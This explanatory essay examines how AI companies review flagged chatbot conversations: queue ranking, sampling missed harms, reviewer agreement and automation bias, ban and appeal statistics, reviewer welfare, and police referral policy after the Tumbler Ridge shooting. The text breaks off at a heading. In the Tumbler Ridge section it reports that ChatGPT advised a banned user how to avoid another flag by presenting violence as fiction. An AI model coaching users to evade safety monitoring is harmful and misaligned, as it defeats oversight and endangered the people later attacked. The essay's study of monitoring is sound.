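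If more flags come in than the team can read, ranking them means those at the bottom never get read. Reviewers will then miss any type of harm that the classifier consistently scores low, and they can't make the corrections that could improve it. Reading in order of arrival avoids this problem. A team that ranks its flags can guard against it by spending part of each day, perhaps a tenth, on flags drawn at random from the bottom of the queue. It should also count the flags it closes unread. Otherwise, a dashboard could show short waits simply because the low-ranked cases have disappeared from it.

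### Evidence from a day of Twitter

The most detailed evidence on ranking and staffing comes from social media. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022. The samples covered eight languages and four countries where most tweets are in English. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 1 in 345, a much higher base rate than the 1 in 10,000 in the chatbot example.

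Neither the widely used hate speech classifiers tested nor GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could reliably decide which tweets to remove. A strict threshold missed much of the hate, and a loose one flagged many harmless tweets. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. Many mistakes involved tweets that were crude or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of those in the top 0.5% of scores. Newer models may do better, but the human annotators agreed only moderately, which limits how well any model can match their labels.

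The same classifiers were much more useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. A moderator who read only those tweets would find a hateful one about every 22 tweets, compared with every 345 when reading at random. The other half were spread through the remaining 96.8%, where a moderator would rarely see them.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a review team. The simulation ranked tweets by their hate score combined with how many likes, replies and shares they received in the first ten minutes. Three moderators read each tweet, and each moderator read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, so the team could review about 267 tweets a day per moderator. The researchers took the number of moderators in each language from a 2023 company report and assumed that 31% of them worked on hate speech.

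With that many moderators, the simulated team prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across the six languages with staffing figures. The teams for English, French and German meaningfully reduced exposure, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were almost unmoderated. German needed roughly 1,000 moderators to prevent a large share of exposure, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result, because the two languages differ in both the amount of content and the quality of the classifier.

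The 24.5% is an estimate of what the reported staff could have done, not what they did. Some of the assumptions make it too low, such as having three people read every tweet, which Twitter probably did not do. Others could make it too high. The simulation assumes that moderators act soon after a tweet appears. It also uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank tweets and to measure the exposure prevented, whereas a real team would have to guess how far a tweet will spread later.

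Twitter's removals show little sign that it ranked tweets by harm. Five months after posting, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, including any that users had deleted themselves. Hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear if they called for violence or had more engagement, though they are rare, so the samples could have missed a small difference. Scams, by contrast, were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets with similar characteristics.

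The researchers estimate that Twitter could have afforded better coverage. At $20 an hour, preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. Doing so in all eight languages would cost 7.9%, or about $400 million a year.

### What carries over to AI outputs

The finding about ranking probably applies to AI outputs too, because it depends on harm being rare and hard to define, and harm in AI outputs is both. A company that cannot trust its classifier to ban users may still be able to trust it to choose what reviewers read first. Differences between languages also matter, because a chatbot company that reports one average waiting time could be reviewing English flags quickly while falling behind on Arabic ones.

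A platform can easily estimate the severity of a harmful tweet from engagement, because the tweet does more harm as more people see it. A private conversation with an AI has one reader, and the worst conversations may look no different from the rest in any traffic statistic, so the reviewer has to estimate severity from the content and the user's history.

Delays in review also have different effects on social platforms and chatbots. Removing a tweet after an hour still prevents most of the exposure if it would have spread for days. A reviewer who reads a chatbot's dangerous instructions an hour later cannot take them back, but can still stop the user from getting more help or warn a possible victim. AI companies have an advantage because they can change how the model answers, while a social platform has little control over what its users write.

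AI outputs also take longer to read than tweets. The simulated moderators spent 36 seconds on each tweet, compared with the five minutes assumed for a conversation. An agent trajectory might take half an hour. At half an hour per flag, the 1,855 daily flags in the example would need 155 reviewers instead of 26.

Agents offer better information for ranking flags, because a tool call can show how much money is moving, whether the action can be undone and whether the recipient is new. In the invoice case, a large payment to a bank account that the agent changed an hour earlier should be first in the queue, even if the email looked ordinary. If a faulty instruction makes an agent skip the same check in 500 runs, software can group the flags so that a reviewer only has to find the cause once. The reviewer should still open several cases from the group, because one of them could be a real attack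 rather than the same harmless fault.

### Sampling what nobody flagged

A company can estimate how many harmful conversations the classifier missed by reading a random sample of unflagged traffic. Random selection matters because any other method, such as choosing by keyword or user complaint, would also miss certain kinds of harmful conversations.

The difficulty is that the sample must be very large. In the example, the classifier misses 100 harmful conversations a day among about 9.95 million unflagged ones, or one in 99,500. To find three, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 conversations, which would take the team of 26 about 160 days if they did nothing else. Even then, three cases would give only a rough estimate, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 98%.

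A smaller sample can be falsely reassuring. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* contains no cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by *n*. At that limit, flagging would miss nearly 3,000 harmful conversations a day, and recall would be only 23%.

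Companies can find more harmful cases in the same reading time by sampling some groups more heavily than others. The flags that the filter discards are the most useful to sample first. In the example, the filter discards about 49,000 flags a day, 45 of them harmful, so reviewers would need to read about 3,300 to find three harmful ones. Conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold are also worth sampling. If half of the missed cases were in the top 3.2% of unflagged scores, a pattern similar to the one on Twitter, reviewers would need to read about 19,000 conversations from that group to find three. They would then have to weight each group by its size to estimate the total. They would also need to read some conversations chosen fully at random, because the classifier gives its lowest scores to the harms it does not recognise.

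Random samples are more practical for common problems that nobody has thought to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations people were having with its chatbot. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so its recall for distress was close to zero.

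A modest sample might have revealed the problem. *AI Psychosis* (2026), an Observer investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that in October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 1 in 1,430. If the rate had been similar earlier, a week of conversations from 10,000 randomly chosen users would have included about seven such people. The rate is uncertain because OpenAI has not disclosed how it detects these cases and warns that its estimates may change significantly.

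Even after finding the problem, OpenAI could not have had people review every case. With no false alarms and one flag a week for each of the 560,000 users, at five minutes per flag, the work would take about 1,100 reviewers. OpenAI could instead have learned from a random sample that it needed to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. To catch this, reviewers reading the sample need a broad instruction, such as to note anything that might be hurting the user or someone else. If they had only a checklist for fraud and child exploitation, they could read all seven users' conversations and mark every one as harmless.

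## How often are reviewers wrong, and what does the work do to them?

Reviewers can err by clearing a harmful conversation or by acting against a harmless one. Counting these errors requires knowing the right answer, and people often disagree about what it is. Researchers therefore tend to measure how often reviewers agree with each other. High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right, since they may all make the same mistake. But if one reviewer would ban a user whom another would clear on the same evidence, the outcome depends on who opens the case.

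### Why reviewers disagree

Some disagreements come from slips, such as marking a chatbot's safe answer as unsafe because the question was alarming. Others come from unclear policy. If a chatbot declines to give dangerous information but explains how to search for it, the rules may not settle whether that counts as a refusal. Reviewers can also hold different values, so one may find a factual answer about sex harmful while another does not. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) draws these distinctions using examples from AI models that labelled public datasets, but human reviewers can disagree for the same reasons. Training can reduce slips and rewriting can fix an unclear rule, but when values differ, someone with authority has to choose.

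Fiction is hard to judge because a novelist and a person using a story as cover may type the same request. The same paper lists hypothetical scenarios among the cases its annotators disagreed on. Reviewers also disagree when they lack context. A reviewer who reads the invoice agent's trajectory without the company's payment policy would not know that the agent skipped a required phone call.

Language and culture also affect reviewers' accuracy. *HateBuffer* (2025) notes that judging whether something is hate speech often takes background knowledge about the person or group it targets.

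### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose reviewers A and B each read the same 1,000 conversations and each mark 100 as harmful.

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A: harmless | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 920 conversations, or 92%. But two people who each picked 100 conversations at random would agree on about 82%, because most of the time both would say "harmless" (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers used:

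kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The 0.56 is consistent with the most important cases in the table, the 140 conversations that at least one reviewer called harmful. Both reviewers called only 60 of those harmful. If each had marked half of all the conversations as harmful, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

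*CourtGuard* (2026) shows the same effect in real data. Three people judged whether AI responses to jailbreak prompts were safe. On one set of 100, they were unanimous 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. On another, they were unanimous only 80% of the time, yet kappa was 0.73. A company that reports only how often its reviewers agree could therefore make them look most reliable on the queues where almost everything is harmless.

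### How well people agree about AI outputs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis and reports how often clinicians agreed when rating the model's responses. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. These percentages include agreement expected by chance, which kappa corrects for. If the clinicians approved half of the responses, kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54. If they approved 80%, it would be only about 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but does not give the breakdown of verdicts needed to calculate kappa.

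Disagreements like these partly average out when a company compares two models over hundreds of responses, but they matter more when a reviewer is deciding what to do about one user. The clinicians were judging the chatbot's replies, which may be easier or harder than judging whether a user is in danger.

Reviewers can disagree even when they are experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of reliability in agent evaluation, identifies them as certified psychiatrists. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from rater disagreement and measurement error. They agreed least on professional boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where agreement was below chance, meaning that when one gave a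 high score, the others tended to give a low one.

*VERA-MH* (2026) reports much better agreement among clinicians than the psychiatrists had. The clinicians used a structured set of questions about suicide risk and, after practising with it together, reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The two studies used different tasks and statistics, so the gap does not measure the effect of the questions, but it suggests that much of the psychiatrists' disagreement may have been avoidable.

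Borderline cases are harder to label. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts that a strong safety classifier had misjudged. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.55, and 27.5% of the prompts received a different safe-or-harmful label from the original dataset's. Ordinary traffic would produce fewer reversals, but a company would most want people to read prompts like these.

*IndicSafe* (2026) compared human verdicts with those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for South Asian languages. Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation and for gender and caste discrimination, and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts. These figures reflect both the model's mistakes and people's, but models and people often struggle with the same material. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), average agreement between 13 models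 and a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that people disagreed about.

There is less evidence about agents. The best example in *Measurement Without Validity* is a check of 812 web tasks, in which pairs of annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.83. But they were judging whether the tasks were well specified, not whether an agent had behaved safely.

### Does a model's label help the reviewer?

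Many review tools show a model's verdict, often with an explanation. This helps when the model is right, but it can lead reviewers to abandon a correct judgement.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 450 people in Germany. Each saw 12 social media posts, two of them illegal, and had to report the illegal ones under the right legal provision. A third worked unaided. Another third saw one provision suggested by an AI with a short rationale, and the rest saw AI arguments for and against several provisions. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

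| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

A plausible wrong suggestion did the most damage. If we take the table at face value, the single suggestion gives better results overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The small advantage when the AI was right could be due to chance. The arguments did not improve people's written reasons or reduce excessive removals when the AI's suggestion was too broad. The participants were members of the public, so trained reviewers may be harder to mislead.

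In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people two candidate answers also helped mainly when the AI was right. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Companies tend to send low-confidence cases like these to human reviewers.

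Showing reviewers something they might have overlooked seems to work better. In *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), 232 people judged whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. Each judged 28 conversations, seven under each of four kinds of assistance, and always saw the verdict of one demographic group of earlier annotators. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with only that verdict and 48.2% when they also saw a model's prediction. Accuracy rose to 60.9% when they saw cues from the conversation picked out by a model trained to find what the earlier verdict had missed. "Right" meant matching the majority of a larger pool of annotators, so the study measured how well people predicted a common opinion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in fact-checking at Google DeepMind. Labels, confidence scores and explanations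 made people rely too much on the AI, while search results and evidence alone led to more appropriate trust.

A model's suggestions can also distort the figures a company uses to check the model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people tagged quotations from community discussions by theme. The majority's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% among people working unaided and by 81% to 87% among those who saw GPT-4's suggestions, including when the screen disclosed that the suggestions came from AI. The suggestions saved no time, though people felt more confident. GPT-4's score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against the assisted tags.

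The tags were not judgements of harm, but the same thing could happen in a review queue. If reviewers see the classifier's verdict before giving their own, the company may overestimate the classifier's precision. Reviewers may also agree with each other more. In one version of the experiment, the share of the model's suggestions that all five annotators endorsed rose from 8% to 38%. Even without a visible label, reviewers know that something flagged the conversation. Mixing some unflagged conversations into the queue would show how much that knowledge affects them.

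### Automated and human labels on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network, publishes its moderation labels, which gives outsiders a rare chance to check a working system. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 10.6 million labels from 2025. They used the delay between a post and its label to infer which kinds of label were mostly automatic, and Bluesky's own reporting largely confirmed their classification. Two researchers then judged 1,000 labelled posts, and a third settled disagreements.

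| Label | Mostly applied by | Median delay | Researchers agreed the post was harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | Software | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
| Self-harm | Software | 10.2 seconds | 91.9% |
| Graphic media | Software | 4.9 seconds | 80.2% |
| Threat | People | 10.8 days | 89.2% |
| Intolerant | People | 13.0 days | 66.7% |
| Rude | People | 8.4 days | 50.9% |

Across all the labels checked, precision was 90.3% for the automated ones and 75.5% for those with more human oversight. People get the harder subjects, so this gap doesn't mean that software is the better judge. Rudeness, for example, is usually harder to recognise than an explicit image because it depends heavily on who is talking to whom.

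The researchers suspect that missing context also lowered the human score, because they judged each post without its thread and most posts labelled rude, intolerant or threatening were replies. That is plausible for individual posts, but it does not explain the whole gap. For threats and intolerance, the researchers agreed with Bluesky slightly more often on replies than on posts that started a thread, although few posts did. Much of the gap probably comes from the subject matter.

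Bluesky's larger problem was failing to label harmful posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six, a recall of 22%. Because the sample contained so few harmful posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 41%. All six had automated labels. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 posts in the categories that human moderators handle, probably because moderators mostly read what users report.

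### What ban and appeal figures reveal

AI companies do not publish individual decisions in this way, so outsiders have only totals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for January to June 2026, and Anthropic published the same counts for the previous half-year.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
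| Reversals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, to about 63,000 a day, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. The bans may have become less accurate, Anthropic may have started reading appeals more carefully, or the mix of bans may have changed. Anthropic's figures cover bans for harmful content, breaches of its terms of service and use from unsupported countries, without a breakdown.

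The 10.6% reversal rate is not an error rate because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Someone who loses an account they use for work has a good reason to appeal, while a spammer may just open a new one. If the reversal rate applied to every ban, about 1.2 million of the bans in early 2026 would have been wrong. Counting only the reversals gives 42,000. The true number could be between these figures and far from both. Neither figure is a firm limit, since Anthropic may reject a valid appeal or restore an account as a second chance. Some appeals will also concern bans from the previous half-year. The page does not state whether people or software decide appeals.

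RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body* reports that the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe ruled against social media companies in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. That share can't be taken as the error rate for all their moderation, because the centre hears only disputes that users bring to it.

A company could estimate its own error rate by drawing 1,000 bans at random and having experienced reviewers decide each case again without seeing the first decision. At five minutes each, this would take only about 83 hours, and it would measure an error rate near 10% to within about two percentage points. The company should report bans for harmful content separately from the rest, and draw a second sample from the flags that reviewers dismissed.

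### What the EU reports disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their moderation. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and can close the account after repeated ones, though the individual violations behind a closure typically come from manual review. A person also reviews appeals. Internal experts regularly check reviewers' work, but the report does not give the error rate they find. It reports that a new version of OpenAI's moderation classifier improved by 42% on the company's own test, but readers cannot work out from this how often the classifier or a reviewer is wrong.

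Like Anthropic's EU overview, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives neither the number of reviewers nor an error rate and leaves the data to separate templates. The letter does explain how OpenAI calculates its figures. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and counts each action separately when it takes several over one item. Its median response time for a broad category is the median of the subcategory medians, so a subcategory with two reports counts as much as one with thousands.

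The law puts heavier duties, including independent audits, on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Anthropic calculated that it was well below that threshold in the six months to October 2025.

Outside these EU reports, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child safety reports but none for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), a policy page updated in July, is vaguer than the 2024 report. It says that staff "may review" flagged content and that OpenAI may reassess a decision on appeal, but it doesn't specify that a person does the reassessment.

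Sometimes the failure comes before any reviewer makes a decision. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's EU reporting form to submit 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers about self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of them, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test covered only two conversations, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles reports in general.

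### What the work does to reviewers

Reviewers of AI outputs may spend their days reading about suicide, child abuse and planned violence. The EU documents from OpenAI and Anthropic do not report reviewers' pay, hours, turnover or health, so outsiders cannot tell from them how many reviewers the work harms or how badly.

Automation does not necessarily make the job easier, because each remaining reviewer spends much more of the day on disturbing material. In the staffing example from the previous section, a reviewer reading 72 flags a day straight from the classifier would see about one truly harmful conversation. If a filter first removed most of the false alarms, the same reviewer would see about 33. On some platforms, people still review nearly all flagged posts. *HateBuffer* cites a 2024 report by the social network X in which software alone handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate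 speech.

The surest way to protect reviewers is to avoid showing them material they don't need to see. Hash matching does this for known abuse images, and Singh and colleagues note that Bluesky's automatic labels for graphic content reduce what moderators have to look at. *HateBuffer* describes a tool that softens hate speech before a moderator reads it. This may suit routine insults, but the exact words of a threat can matter, so the reviewer should be able to open the original.

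Companies can also limit the hours anyone spends on the worst queues, rotate staff and offer counselling. These precautions are sensible, but a company should track reviewers' sleep, distress and sick leave over time to check whether the precautions work. It should include people who have quit, because a survey of current staff would miss those the work harmed most.

### Which remedies are worth the time?

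Clearer guidelines are a good place to start because they take little time per case. Five reviewers could independently read the same 100 conversations, which would take about 42 hours, and then discuss where they disagreed. The discussion would show which rules need rewriting and which cases senior staff should decide. *VERA-MH* credits its agreement partly to narrower questions and a fixed order for answering them. A clear rule can still be wrong. Reviewers who escalated only threats with a named target would agree with each other but miss attackers who don't name one.

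Hiding the model's verdict until reviewers have recorded their own verdicts takes little effort and keeps the company's accuracy figures reliable. Reviewers could then see the evidence on both sides. If seeing it slowed them down as much as it did Sekwenz and colleagues' participants, a team of 26 would need about four more people.

If two people read each flag independently and a third breaks ties, reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time would reach the wrong result in 2.8% of cases, provided their mistakes were unrelated. Reviewers follow the same rules and often lack the same context, so the actual gain would be smaller. Singh and colleagues needed their third reader for 173 of 2,000 posts, or nearly 2.1 readings per post. At that rate, reviewing every flag this way would more than double both the staff and the amount of disturbing material they read. Multiple readings make more sense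 for permanent bans, possible threats to life and a random sample of everything else.

Specialist panels suit the few cases that require expertise, but they also need good questions. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise reliability from 0.27 to only about 0.52, and reaching 0.80 would take about 11 psychiatrists per response.

One way to reduce reviewers' work is to have several models judge each case and send people only those on which the models disagree. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) tried this on 171 samples of Korean hate speech. Three models agreed on 143, leaving 28 for human moderators who were not native Korean speakers. The moderators were right about 75% of these, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. But the models agreed on the wrong answer in 31 of the 143 cases, so about four in five of the final errors were in cases no person read.

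## When should a company report a user to police or family?

When reviewers disagree about a possible threat of violence, someone has to decide whether to make a referral, meaning a report to police or another outside body. Staying silent may leave an attack unreported, but reporting too readily may send armed officers to the home of someone who was joking. Much of the current debate goes back to a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada.

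### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The managers decided that the account did not meet OpenAI's threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

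Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it learned of later. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT then advised her on how to avoid another flag by leaving out real places and presenting the violence as fiction, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

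OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Later that month, it told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that it had loosened its criteria and would now refer the account it had banned in June. It also promised Canadian police a direct contact point, The Logic reported. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* notes that the letter revealed the second account. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*).

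Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month. Another 30 plaintiffs sued in early September, after mediation failed. The province's premier, David Eby, blames OpenAI for walking away from the mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province and the school district sued on September 21. By November there were 41 suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities.

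On December 3, a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. The court plans to unseal the logs on December 8. They should contain much of what the reviewers saw, but not the managers' reasons for overruling them.

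Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The province claims in its complaint that one call to the police could have, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. OpenAI told the court that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the legal scholar Robert Diab writes that police and mental health professionals already knew a good deal about Van Rootselaar, including concerns about firearms. He takes this as a reason not to blame the company, which had only the conversations. But it is also an argument for referral. If OpenAI lacked the context to judge the threat and the police had it, a referral would have let the police judge the conversations in that context.

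### What OpenAI changed

Under its April 2026 wording, which is close to the old one, OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". However, a user no longer has to state the target, means and timing of an attack. Under a stricter reading, a reviewer who found no date in the conversation could conclude that the risk was not imminent.

The word "imminent" is still hard to apply, and two reviewers could easily interpret it differently. Van Rootselaar attacked nearly eight months after the ban, so no reviewer in June 2025 could have known of an attack planned for the next few days. If OpenAI would now refer the same account, it must be interpreting "imminent" broadly or giving it less weight.

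OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement have risen sharply. Mint, another outlet summarising the Wall Street Journal, puts the earlier figure at about 15 to 30 a year. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 between July and September 2026. At that pace it would make at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier figure.

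The total number of referrals cannot establish whether they are disrupting violent plots, as OpenAI says they are. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned a specific person, or how many led to an arrest. OpenAI also gave no number of users or conversations for comparison. The increase could come from the looser criteria, more users, better detection, or staff working through a backlog. The two figures may also count different things, since one comes from unnamed insiders and the other from the company.

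Reassessing old flags under the new criteria would separate some of these causes. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Solomon asked the company to review everything it had flagged in the previous year and reassess whether to refer it to the police. If OpenAI did this with the new criteria and published the number of extra referrals, outsiders could see how far the threshold had moved, because the traffic would be the same.

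OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, but the company has not committed to breaking down referrals by country or reporting their outcomes. To judge the policy, readers would also need to know what happened in the cases that staff escalated but decided not to refer, because a company could make 200 accurate referrals and still miss users who later carry out attacks.

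### What a referral can prevent, and what it can cost

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the chance that a user will carry out an attack, *s* the chance that a referral would stop it, *H* the harm of the attack and *C* the harm of a needless police visit. Referral does more good than harm when:

*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and police would stop one planned attack in five. The company should then report anyone with more than about a 0.5% chance of attacking. At that threshold, police would make around 1,000 needless visits for each attack they prevented. If the visits were armed raids that did ten times the harm, the threshold would rise to about 5%, so it depends partly on how the police respond, which the company does not control. These values are invented, and people will disagree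 strongly about them, but both thresholds are far below the probability that most reviewers would call "credible".

Reviewers cannot estimate such small probabilities well. Mint describes a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school with ChatGPT. He uploaded photos of himself with a gun, a map of the school and pictures of students he imagined killing. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. From what is public, his conversations look at least as alarming as Van Rootselaar's. OpenAI did report a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting.

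Those who want more referrals can point to the cases of both teenagers. Even if the Texas case ends without violence, staying silent risked other people's lives. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* also supports their view. It reports that OpenAI banned users who sought information on biological weapons and poisons, but that the company didn't tell the police. A ban alone does little against a determined person, who can open another account or move to a model that nobody monitors, while the company loses sight of them.

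One argument for restraint is Diab's, that chatbots handle so much fictional, emotional and hypothetical violence that a duty to report would flood the police with it. But a company cannot ignore violence presented as fiction, since ChatGPT reportedly advised Van Rootselaar to use fiction as cover. Reviewers therefore have to look for details a story would not need, such as a map of the user's own school.

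Police visits can also cause harm. OpenAI argued in the internal debate that officers arriving unannounced would distress a young person and their family. The danger is greater if officers come expecting an attacker and the user is suicidal or owns a gun.

Someone with a stolen password or a few minutes alone with an ex-partner's phone could also type a threat to get the account holder reported to police. The company might be able to detect a login from an unfamiliar device, but not a message someone else typed on the owner's phone. Police should therefore treat the report as a lead to check, not as proof that the account holder wrote the messages.

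The hardest harm to measure from reporting users is that others may stop confiding in chatbots. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* notes that fear of unwanted intervention keeps some people from calling 988, the US suicide and crisis line, even though the line treats police as a last resort. If people with violent thoughts react the same way, a stricter reporting policy could drive away users a chatbot might have calmed down. But that evidence is about seeking help with suicidal thoughts, and someone planning a murder may have different reasons for confiding in a chatbot. A company could look for an effect by tracking whether users talk less about violence after a widely reported arrest, but a drop could also mean that they moved to another service.

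### What happened after some referrals

The table lists the outcomes of several cases from 2026, according to news reports. The first four rows come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, and the last from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*.

| Chatbot and place | What the user wrote | What followed |
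|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Florida | In March, about killing an ex-girlfriend | Guilty plea and eight years' probation |
| Claude, San Antonio | On August 11, about shooting at a nearby elementary school | Arrest on a felony charge |
| Claude, San Francisco | On August 14, a threat to Anthropic's chief executive and a claim to have bought a rifle | No arrest or charge |
| Claude, Florida | On September 26, a threat to shoot up a sheriff's office | Felony charge |
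| Claude, South Korea | On November 24, a threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters | A search on December 2 found no explosives |

The South Korean user said he had been joking out of frustration with Claude's answers. Police kept a tactical unit on standby during the search. They did not formally book him, but may still seek charges.

No one can estimate a false alarm rate from these cases, because arrests are much more likely to make the news than visits that find nothing. A conviction does not prove that police prevented an attack either, because both Florida users were charged under a law against written threats, which does not require prosecutors to show that the person would have acted. In the sheriff's office case, a court may have to decide whether that law covers something typed to a chatbot. The law applies to threats that another person may be able to view, and Anthropic's reviewers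 did view this one.

The South Korean referral was also slow. Eight days passed between the messages and the search, while the case went from Anthropic to the FBI and then to the Korean police. If the user had been serious, he might have acted long before officers arrived. A company that refers only imminent threats needs a faster route than this and reviewers who read flags in time.

### The arrest in Brazil

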